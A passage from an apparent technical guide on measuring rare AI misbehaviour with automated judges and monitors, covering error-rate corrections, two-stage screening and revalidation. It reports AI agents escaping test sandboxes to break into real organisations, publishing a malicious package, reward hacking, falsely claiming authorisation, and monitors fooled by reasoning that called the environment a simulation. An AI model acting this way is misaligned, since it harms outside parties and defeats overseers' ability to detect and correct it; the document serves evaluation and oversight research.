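For the sycophancy judge, this ratio is 4.5. With 500 labels, that split gives a margin of error of about ±2.8 percentage points, compared with ±3.5 for an equal split. The rule is an approximation that assumes a fairly accurate judge. The full variance formula puts the best ratio closer to 7.6, but the difference in margin is negligible. A random sample of 500 transcripts, which would contain about 33 positives, gives almost as small a margin. Searching for extra positives therefore does little to narrow the margin of error on a corrected rate when the behaviour is this rare.

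### Prediction-powered inference

A second method skips the two error rates. The team has people label a random subset of the transcripts, averages the difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts, and adds that average to the flagged share:

corrected rate = flagged share of all transcripts + average of (human label − judge's verdict) in the subset

Suppose the judge flags 10% of all transcripts. In a random sample of 500, it flags 55 (11%) and people find 36 true cases (7.2%). The judge's rate in the sample is 3.8 points too high, so the corrected rate for all transcripts is 10% − 3.8 points = 6.2%. This is lower than the 7.2% people found because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of all transcripts, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more of the behaviour than usual. The method also works for average scores on a scale.

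This example trusts the judge completely when it moves the estimate down by a full point. A refinement called PPI++ moves it by only a fraction λ of that:

corrected rate = human rate in subset + λ × (flagged share of all transcripts − flagged share of subset)

For the sycophancy judge, the λ that gives the smallest variance is about 0.5, so the estimate would be 6.7%. As the judge gets worse, λ approaches zero and the method relies on the human labels alone.

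*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the basic method has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples if the labelled transcripts are a random subset. It also shows that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ matches the most precise estimator the paper's theory allows. The table applies the paper's variance formulas to 500 random labels, 10,000 judged transcripts and a true rate of 6.7%.

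| Method | Judge with 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity | Judge with 90% sensitivity, 99.5% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.2 points | ±2.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.9 points | ±1.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.2 points | ±1.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.7 points | ±1.0 points |

With the weaker judge, averaging the 500 human labels alone would give a more precise estimate than Rogan–Gladen, because Rogan–Gladen uses those labels only to measure the judge's errors and not to estimate directly how common the behaviour is. With the better judge, the choice of method hardly matters.

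But Rogan–Gladen allows the labelled set to contain any mix of positives and negatives. Suppose the team had enriched its labelled set until half the transcripts were sycophantic. The weaker judge would flag 42.5% of that set, so the average difference would be +7.5 points, and basic prediction-powered inference would turn a flagged share of 10% into 17.5%. Weighting the transcripts by their recorded selection probabilities would fix this. Lee and colleagues simulated such a mismatch, with a true rate of 50% in the material under evaluation and 25% to 75% in the labelled set. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout.

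### How many labels a judge can save

Lee and colleagues worked out when Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged transcripts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge does not help at any true rate unless both are above about 85%. The threshold is much higher for rare behaviours, at about 96% for a true rate of 5% and 99% for a true rate of 1%.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it.

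In large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as human labels alone, but it may not reduce the number of labels needed by much. With unlimited judged transcripts, the fractional reduction equals the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. This is 39% for the weaker judge in the table and 82% for the better one. If the behaviour occurred in only 1% of transcripts, the reduction for the weaker judge would be just 10%.

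*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it is evaluating, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller. For example, if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and a judge is right about 80% of both the correct and the incorrect answers, the correction method PPI++ saves about 26% of the labels.

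This limit matters most for new frontier models, which may be better at a task than any available judge. It also matters for rare behaviours. A model that behaves well in 99% of transcripts counts as "right" in all of those, so a judge that is wrong in 5% of transcripts is right less often than the model, and the limit applies however capable the judge is.

### Reusing error rates for another model

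Rogan–Gladen would save far more labels if a team could measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every later model. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the behaviour is present, and not on which model wrote the transcript. Prediction-powered inference generally needs fresh labels for every model, because the difference between human and judge labels depends on how common the behaviour is in each model.

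In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers, so Fiedler could compare every estimate with the truth. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

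| Method | Maths (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge favoured Qwen, and correcting with shared error rates made Qwen's apparent lead two and a half times as large. This correction divides the uncorrected difference between the models by J, so when J is positive it can enlarge the difference but never reverse its sign. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers, which turned a difference of −12.7 into one of about −33.

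Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval more than 100 points wide. The judge's J on Gemma's biology answers was only 0.09, with an interval that included zero. At J = 0, the judge flags correct and incorrect answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about accuracy. When J is just above zero, the correction greatly magnifies small errors. At J = 0.05, for example, a one-point error in the flagged share moves the corrected rate by 20 points.

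PPI++ works better with a weak judge because it doesn't divide by J. In biology, its estimate had the right sign but overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler concludes that, with a judge this poor, researchers should make a weaker claim rather than look for a better formula.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero before applying shared error rates. Passing this check isn't enough. In the maths results, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied. The check also requires human labels from each model, so sharing error rates saves less labelling.

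For a new target model, it is therefore usually safer to draw a fresh random sample and use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen with reused error rates is easier to defend when the judge's sensitivity and specificity have been nearly the same on several earlier models and the reported difference is large compared with the remaining variation.

### Correcting by precision

A simpler correction multiplies the flagged share by the judge's precision, which a team can measure by reading only flagged transcripts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used this correction to compare attacks. It removes false alarms but leaves out the cases the judge missed, so it underestimates the true rate. For the sycophancy judge, precision is 53%, so a flagged share of 10% becomes 5.3%, while the true rate is 6.7%.

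A team can add those cases by labelling a random sample of unflagged transcripts. In the earlier example of verification bias, this gave an estimate of 300 + 95 true cases among 10,000 transcripts, or about 4%. That is a sound estimate of the true rate in those transcripts, and it doesn't require dividing by J.

The problem comes when someone applies the precision measured on one model to another. In the next table, the judge's sensitivity stays at 80% and its specificity at 95%, and only the true rate changes.

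| True rate in the new model | Flagged | Flagged × old precision | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 3.1% | 1% |
| 6.7% | 10% | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 14.7% | 30% |

Correcting by the old precision gives three times the true rate for the best-behaved model and half the true rate for the worst, so a thirtyfold difference looks fivefold. Adding the missed cases at their old rate pushes the first row's estimate even further above the true rate, to 4.5%, because unflagged transcripts from a well-behaved model contain far fewer misses than the old rate implies.

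### Estimates below zero

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a negative rate whenever the judge flags a smaller share of outputs than its estimated false-alarm rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) measured how often four language models recommended items that were not in a shop's or website's catalogue. A judge decided whether each recommended title matched a catalogue entry, and a person checked 201 of the titles. On MovieLens, a catalogue of films, the judge flagged between 0.6% and 2.7% of titles as invented, and the corrected rate was negative for three of the four models.

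Ravikumar explains that the human labels for MovieLens included only three titles missing from the catalogue. Ravikumar treats a title in the catalogue as the positive case, so the judge's specificity rested on those three labels. The published figures imply that the judge got all three right and made its only MovieLens mistake on one of 40 genuine titles. That mistake is a further problem because it gives a false-alarm rate of 2.5% for detecting invented titles, which is higher than three of the four reported rates (0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%). Subtracting 2.5 percentage points from each reported rate makes only those three negative.

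The outcome therefore depended on a single label. The 95% interval for one error in 40 is 0.4% to 13%, and with an error rate of 0.4% none of the four corrected rates would have been negative. The three missing titles add more uncertainty, because three correct verdicts out of three are compatible with the judge catching as few as 44% of invented titles. Ravikumar sensibly kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

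An estimate can be negative because the validation set was too small, or because specificity was measured on harder negatives than the judge normally scores, such as transcripts chosen because their scores were close to the threshold. In the second case, the correction subtracts false alarms that never happened. Replacing a negative estimate with zero hides this possibility. It is more informative to report the flagged share, the estimated false-alarm rate and the upper end of the interval.

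The correction worked better on a catalogue of Amazon toys, where the judge flagged far more invented titles. It widened the range of the four models' rates from 49.3–61.0% to 44.4–65.4%. This nearly doubled the gap between the best and worst models, so any part of the gap caused by the judge treating the models differently would have grown by the same factor.

### A published rate of 0.8%

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security startup Gray Swan, includes a benchmark for reward hacking, meaning cheating to complete a task. In December 2026 it listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as cheating in 0.8% of runs. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

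The rates in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) are averages over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant of a scenario runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. Deciding whether an action like that counts as cheating takes some judgement, so a grader could miss some cheating and also flag actions that aren't cheating.

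The tracker's overview explains what the percentages measure but doesn't give the grader's sensitivity or specificity. Anyone relying on small differences should look for those figures in the methodology Gray Swan publishes with the results. They matter a great deal when rates are low, because a grader with 99% specificity would report cheating in about 1% of runs by a model that never cheats. The table shows what the two published rates would mean under different assumptions.

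| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8% reported) | Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1% reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 99% | below zero | 3.9% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 0.6% | 7.3% |

Claude Fable 5.2 cheats more often in every row, which follows from assuming that the grader has the same error rates on both models. The size of the gap is much less certain. In the rows where both estimates are positive, Claude cheats between five and twelve times as often. If the grader's error rates differ between the models, even the order could change. For example, a specificity of 96% on Claude's runs would produce enough false positives to account for nearly all of its reported 4.1%.

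The grader flagged only 0.8% of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, so even if every flag was a mistake, the grader's specificity on that model was probably about 99% or higher. The number of runs limits this evidence. If there were 500, four would have been flagged, and the 95% interval for the flagged share would be 0.3% to 2.0%. The repeated runs of each scenario would probably make the real interval wider.

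Methods for detecting cheating don't always have high specificity. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 by reading unusually high-scoring runs and by having another model report suspicious ones. Both methods had a very high false-positive rate, and they also missed cases. When METR's staff read every run in three families of tasks, they found far more attempts to cheat than the high scores had revealed, because many of the attempts had failed.

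Two government bodies have been more explicit about the errors in their own figures for cheating. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, refined its monitor to reduce false positives, tested it on known examples of cheating to estimate how much cheating it missed, and describes its results as lower bounds. They are lower bounds only if the remaining false positives are fewer than the missed cases, which is harder to ensure when cheating is rare. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, so its counts are lower bounds as long as the reviewers were right.

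When the rate is as low as 0.8%, confirming the flags also takes much less work than estimating specificity precisely enough to correct the rate. That estimate could take thousands of labelled runs, whereas a set of 500 runs would have only about four flagged runs to read.

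## Screening first and confirming afterwards

Four flagged runs take little time to read, but a tool that scans a large collection of transcripts may flag thousands, most of them wrongly. The tool can still be useful if a more reliable test then checks everything it flags. Doctors use mammograms this way. Most women called back after a mammogram do not have cancer, and further tests find those who do.

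### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts show a behaviour. A screening judge with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 95 of the 100 real cases and 1,998 of the other 99,900. A confirmatory test with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity then checks only the flagged transcripts.

| | Transcripts | Real cases | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
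| Flagged by the screen | 2,093 | 95 | 4.5% |
| Confirmed | 110 | 90 | 82% |

The confirmatory test would not have been enough by itself. On the whole collection, it would have raised 999 false alarms, and fewer than 9% of its flags would have been correct. If the test requires a person to read each transcript for ten minutes, it would also have taken more than 16,000 hours, compared with about 350 hours for only the transcripts flagged by the screen.

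If the two tests make their mistakes independently, their combined error rates are:

combined sensitivity = screen's sensitivity × confirmatory test's sensitivity

combined specificity = 1 − (1 − screen's specificity) × (1 − confirmatory test's specificity)

Here the combined sensitivity is 90% and the combined specificity is 99.98%. The next table changes one rate at a time.

| Change | Flags to check | Real cases confirmed | False alarms left | Precision |
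|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,093 | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Screen's sensitivity falls to 70% | 2,068 | 67 | 20 | 77% |
| Screen's specificity falls to 90% | 10,085 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Confirmatory test's specificity falls to 90% | 2,093 | 90 | 200 | 31% |

The less sensitive screen permanently loses 24 more cases, because nobody checks what it didn't flag. The less specific screen mainly adds reading time, although some of its extra false alarms also get past the confirmatory test. So a team should set the screen's threshold low enough to catch nearly every real case, as long as it can check all the flags. The confirmatory test needs high specificity because no later stage will correct its false alarms. Its sensitivity matters too, since any real case it rejects is also lost.

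### When both tests make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption. The screen's 1,998 false alarms are harmless transcripts that resemble the behaviour, so the confirmatory test may misclassify them too. If it wrongly confirms 30% of them, 599 false alarms remain and only 13% of the confirmed cases are real. The confirmatory test could still have 99% specificity on the whole collection if it made only 400 mistakes on the harmless transcripts that the screen did not flag.

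A team therefore needs to measure the confirmatory test's specificity on the screen's false alarms. To rule out a false-confirmation rate above 1%, the team would need to run the test on about 300 false alarms and have it correctly reject them all.

Shared errors don't always do harm. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that clear some mammograms so that no radiologist reads them. A patient counts as positive only if both the AI and the radiologist flag the mammogram. In several mathematical models, screening this way became less accurate as the AI's and radiologist's scores grew more correlated on healthy patients, but more accurate as they grew more correlated on patients with cancer. Three mammography datasets were consistent with the theory.

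Two tests can also miss the same transcripts. In the example, each test misses five of the 100 real cases. If they miss the same five, the confirmatory test accepts all 95 real cases that the screen flagged, and combined sensitivity is 95% rather than 90%. But nobody could then use the confirmatory test to find the cases the screen missed.

A human reviewer can add errors by trusting the screen. If the reviewer accepts 10% of flags without checking them and judges the rest as before, the number of false alarms left rises from 20 to 218, and precision falls to 29%. Hiding the screen's verdicts and mixing in some unflagged transcripts helps with this, as it does in labelling. A reviewer who has dismissed twenty false alarms in a row may also dismiss the next transcript too quickly.

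Using a second judge from the same model family is riskier still. According to Business Standard, a paper that Anthropic published in November 2026 warns that judges may favour models from their own company, and may rate a reply as safe because it includes a warning, even if it also contains harmful information. A closely related second judge may well make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, it would repeat every verdict, and the team would have 2,093 "confirmed" cases, of which 4.5% were real. Choosing a judge from another developer may reduce the overlap, but judges from different developers also share errors. Giving the second judge different evidence, such as the files an agent changed, probably helps more.

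### Looking for what the screen missed

The usual remedy for missed cases is to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, but this is slow when the behaviour is rare. In the example, five real cases remain among 97,907 unflagged transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 would take about 170 hours to read and has a 95% chance of containing none of them. Finding none would still be compatible with about 290 missed cases, which would mean the screen's sensitivity was only 25%.

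To rule out ten or more misses, the team would have to read about 25,000 unflagged transcripts and find none. That would take more than 4,000 hours, about twelve times as long as checking the flags. A smaller sample is still worth reading because it can reveal a screen that misses many cases. If the screen had missed 1,000 cases, a sample of 1,000 transcripts would contain about ten of them.

Checking for positives that the screen missed takes less work if a team samples more heavily just below the threshold and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The team can also run the screen on transcripts already known to be positive, or search the same material with a different kind of tool.

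A screen also misses anything outside the material it checks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of its models. Automated monitors check samples of the traffic, a second stage filters out false positives, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining trajectories (records of an agent's actions) each week. One monitor covers 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that uses tools.

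A monitor that reads 0.2% of transcripts has an 86% chance of reading at least one that contains a given behaviour if the behaviour appears in 1,000 transcripts. If it appears in only one, the chance is 0.2%, however good the monitor is. Sampling can therefore reveal common behaviours but is a poor way to catch a single serious incident.

The same report shows how little a review of flagged transcripts can reveal about misuse that wasn't flagged. For almost a year, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were off for contractors who rated the models' replies, which affected about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the transcripts that Anthropic had kept. The scan flagged 62 transcripts that weren't from deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them. This is good evidence about those 62 transcripts, but it doesn't show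 whether the scan missed misuse in others.

### Anthropic's search for real break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then searched its own records for similar cases, reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In these tests, a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text.

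Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents involving six runs. In each incident, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left it connected, and it broke into a real organisation's systems. Six of 141,006 runs is a base rate of about 0.004%. A screen with 98% specificity would have wrongly flagged about 2,800 of these runs.

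Some of the evidence came from outside the transcripts. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, and the two it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic reported in September that, to move quickly, it had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. This second search found the same four incidents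 and no others that were as serious.

The first stage was a sensible screen because a model can't attack a system on the internet without access to it. Looking for traces of access could therefore catch nearly all cases without judging the model's behaviour. But this stage left 9.2 million transcripts, far too many for people to read. At ten minutes each, they would take about 1.5 million hours. Even a second stage with a specificity of 99.9% would pass on about 9,200 false alarms.

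Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the wider search would find unknown ones. Four out of four is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 51%, and the people who designed the search already knew what these incidents looked like.

Anthropic also used the three original incidents to test part of its routine monitoring, a prompted judge followed by a filter. This monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

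Removing the reasoning from every transcript would instead cause the monitor to miss some harm. In the incident involving an internal research model, the monitor raised a flag only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. A safer design would screen each transcript with and without the reasoning and check it if the monitor flagged either version, although this would produce more false alarms.

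### What can confirm a flag

The best confirmation depends on the behaviour. The table gives some reasonable choices.

| Flagged behaviour | Possible confirmation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy or harmful advice | An expert in the subject reads the transcript | Experts may disagree about borderline replies |
| Attacking outside systems | Network logs and the affected organisation's records | The logs may no longer exist |
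| Cheating on a task | Inspecting the changed files, then rerunning the task without the shortcut | The model may behave differently in the rerun |
| Taking drastic action unprompted | Replaying the scenario without leading messages | Earlier parts of the transcript still influence the model |
| Deliberate underperformance | A test that compares results with and without a reason to underperform | The model may recognise the test |
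| Misrepresenting its own beliefs | Follow-up questions and analysis of its internal activations | Neither is reliable enough alone |

Expert readers need expertise that matches the risk. Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommends involving psychologists, biologists or political scientists, depending on the subject. A psychologist might notice a model encouraging a user's delusion in a conversation that a programmer would find merely friendly.

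Logs are usually the best evidence of what an agent did because they don't depend on the agent's own account, but someone has to collect and keep them. A commentary in SC Media recommends that evaluators record the environment version, network rules and permitted targets for every run, because someone who discovers a fault months later may find that the logs have expired. A follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the office of US Rep. Casar, asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them.

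Replaying a scenario can test an explanation that can't be settled by reading the transcript. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target. Anthropic restarted the transcript at several points with altered evidence. With the original evidence, the model acted against the company's site in about 69% of replays. Adding a record that showed the company was real made almost no difference (67%). A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The attack therefore seems to have depended on whether the model thought it had permission rather than whether it thought the company was real.

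Replays can also show that a reassuring event was partly luck. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its internal research model had stopped once it realised its target was real. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed away only about 5.5% of the time. But a replay starts with the earlier attack already in the transcript, which may encourage the model to continue. Replay percentages therefore don't show how often the model would behave this way from the start.

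A purpose-built test avoids that problem by starting afresh. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, however, the model correctly believed that at least part of the situation was fake. The test confirms that the behaviour recurs, but it is weaker evidence of how often the behaviour would occur against systems the model believed were real.

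Questioning the model afterwards takes little effort, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Claude Opus 4.7 replied that it was authorised to access the real company's system in 75% of samples. When the researchers then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company, the model admitted every time that it had no such permission. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when told that its answer was private (27% against 13%).

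Analysis of a model's internal activations doesn't rely on its answers. Anthropic used one method that turns activations into written descriptions and another that measures how strongly activations resemble those associated with a particular word. The descriptions can be invented, so the researchers gave more weight to findings that both methods supported. They still put more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers, which they had more experience interpreting. Internal analysis can support a confirmation, but it isn't yet a good confirmatory test by itself.

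There is no good way to confirm some claims. According to ai.rud.is, an agent at Anthropic deleted a large number of computing jobs while outside the company's monitoring. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Beliefs and intentions are difficult to confirm even with a full transcript. Anthropic first described the July incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After the replays and other analyses, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their actions reckless, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote.

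A team without a confirmatory test can often narrow its claim to something it can check. For instance, it may be able to confirm that an agent deleted other people's jobs without knowing whether the agent meant to. If it can't check even the narrower claim, it should report the flag as unconfirmed. Calling the flag confirmed because another judge agreed would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

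### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model's abilities require extra safeguards, also combines tests that are easy to run with tests that take more work. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI calls the easier tests scalable evaluations. They are automated, and each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. The more demanding tests, called deep dives, can include attempts by experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations.

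Every model the policy covers goes through the scalable evaluations before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, then reviews the results. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, or ask for a deep dive. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may also conclude that the model lacks the ability and recommend no further action.

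Unlike in the transcript example, OpenAI can act on a positive result here without confirming it first. As in other tests for dangerous abilities, the greater risk is a false negative, since a low score can end the inquiry without a deep dive. OpenAI tries to make the automated tests more sensitive by using a version of the model that almost never refuses, the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. It also treats any single assessment result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. OpenAI says that deep dives check whether the scalable evaluations are measuring the right things, but deep dives can reveal false negatives only if some are done on models with low scores.

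OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a decision that used the two kinds of evidence. Internal evaluations of Astra, then an unreleased model, showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded from these results and experts' assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the highest level in the framework. This standard is cautious because it requires action before anyone has confirmed that the model has the capability.

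OpenAI says it wants its evaluations to have high precision and high recall (also called sensitivity), but its description of the two tiers sets no minimum for either. Anthropic has published how many transcripts its two searches covered, but not their sensitivity or specificity. Its tests of the monitor on known incidents are useful, but three incidents are too few to estimate an error rate. OpenAI's published precision and sensitivity for its deception monitor are much closer to what a reader needs.

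Testing one stage doesn't show how well the whole system works. In April 2026, Anthropic amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to clarify that deliberate attempts to defeat its monitoring had covered one key component, not the full system. The full system's sensitivity also depends on how much traffic it reads, what the filter discards and whether the final human reviewers recognise a real case.

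### Whether a tool can stand alone

Some people think that automated audits should only be used for screening, and that a person should check anything that affects a decision. There is good evidence for caution, since judges' error rates change with the material and an auditor can provoke the behaviour it is supposed to observe. Anthropic advises more caution about absolute rates from a single automated grader than about comparisons between conditions. The tools may be far from ready for questions that call for expert judgement. Business Standard reports that a model tested on Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which asks models to judge proposals for AI safety research, agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time.

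But requiring people to confirm every flag protects only against false positives. Anthropic's own automated auditing, which uses a more elaborate version of Petri, did not reveal before release that misalignment as severe as Claude Mythos 5's was present. Having people check the flags would not have helped, because the audit had not elicited the problem. Anyone who is reassured by a clean audit is relying on the tool alone, even if people confirm every flag.

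Human confirmation can also add little or come too late. A program that checks whether a reservation exists can be more reliable than a person reading the agent's message, and a monitor that blocks dangerous actions has to decide before the action runs. In the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier can deny an action and let the agent try something else. After three denials in a row, Claude Code asks the user. A mistaken denial usually does little harm, so waiting for a person each time would make little sense. The classifier still needs validation, because it would have blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in that model's incident but only 7% of the internal research model's.

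When people could check transcripts later, whether they need to depends largely on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a team wants at least 90% of a judge's flags to be correct without confirmation, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95%. If the behaviour appears in 30% of transcripts, a specificity of about 95.5% is enough. A good judge with a detailed rubric might achieve that for an explicit behaviour such as refusal, and a few hundred labelled negatives could provide reasonable evidence that it had. If the behaviour appears in 0.1% of transcripts, the judge needs a specificity of about 99.99%. Showing this would take around 30,000 labelled negatives with no false alarms, so confirming the flags is much less work.

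The screening-only view is therefore right for most claims about rare behaviours, particularly an accusation that a model committed sabotage in a specific run. It is too strict for common, explicit behaviours where the tool has already done well on similar material. It is also too strict for claims about rates, because a team can correct the reported rate by labelling a random sample, without confirming each flag.

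## When a validation must be repeated and what to report

A tool that did well on similar material last year may now have a new judge prompt or a new auditor, and it is probably evaluating newer models. A full validation takes hundreds of labels, so most teams will need a quick recheck after each change to decide whether to repeat it.

### Changes that call for a recheck

| Change | What is most likely to move | Quick recheck |
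|---|---|---|
| New judge model, prompt or threshold | Either of the judge's rates | Rescore the transcripts that people have already labelled |
| New auditor, or new material for it to use | The whole audit's sensitivity | Rerun the audit on a planted-behaviour model and its clean copy |
| New target model | The judge's specificity if the model writes differently, and the audit's sensitivity if it recognises tests | Label a small random sample of its flagged and unflagged transcripts |
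| New scenarios | The base rate, and precision with it | Label a sample from the new scenarios and run some old ones alongside |
| New language | Often the judge's sensitivity | Have native speakers label original transcripts in that language |
| Target model trained against the judge | The judge's sensitivity, which falls | Have people read new transcripts that the judge passed |

The middle column gives reasonable expectations, not measured effects, and any of these changes could move both rates.

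Replacing the judge is the easiest change to check because the labels describe the transcripts and so stay valid. The team should compare the old and new judges on each transcript, not just their totals. If each judge catches 80 of 100 positives, they may have caught the same 80 or have only 60 in common. In the second case, the new judge misses 20 positives that the old one caught, and reading those 20 may reveal a new blind spot.

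A judge can also change without the team changing it. Companies may serve the same model in a degraded form, for example because of a software bug or a less precise copy of its weights, according to *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments. This warning is about target models, but a judge that runs on the same kind of service could degrade in the same way. Rescoring a fixed set of 100 labelled transcripts every month would reveal a large change.

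For a new language, a team could translate its labelled transcripts and rescore them. This tests whether the judge can read the language, but translations leave out much of what makes real conversations hard to judge. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* points out that slang, coded terms and cultural norms vary by region and affect both how users express a risk and what counts as a good reply.

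Training a model against the judge can do the most damage to an earlier validation. Suppose a model is sycophantic in 1,000 of 10,000 replies and the judge catches 800 of them. The developer then trains the model to avoid being flagged. If this removes only the kinds of sycophancy that the judge can detect, the other 200 sycophantic replies remain and the judge catches none of them. Its sensitivity has fallen from 80% to zero, although the judge itself is unchanged, and its results now suggest that the problem has gone. Real training is less selective and may also reduce the sycophancy that the judge misses. But the developer can't use the old labelled transcripts to measure how much remains, because they come from before the training.

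A quick recheck can detect a large drop in a judge's sensitivity but will often miss a moderate one. Suppose sensitivity was 85% at validation, and the team rechecks the judge on 30 new positive examples, planning to repeat the full validation if it misses nine or more. If sensitivity hasn't changed, the recheck will trigger an unnecessary repeat about 3% of the time. It will trigger a repeat 91% of the time if sensitivity has fallen to 60%, but only 33% of the time if it has fallen to 75%.

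### What the auditor has to read

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much a Petri audit depends on the material available to its auditor. They audited coding agents for three behaviours: building something harmful when the request looks like ordinary work, reward hacking (making a project's checks report success without doing the work), and sycophancy (endorsing a defective code change under user pressure).

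Two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each audited two target models, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The auditor worked with no extra material, with a real open-source codebase for inspiration, or with transcripts of the target model on a related benchmark. Almost every combination had 20 runs of up to 60 turns. The table shows the average score from a panel of three judges on Petri's 1-to-10 scale.

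| Behaviour | Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6, DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| | GPT-5.6, Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
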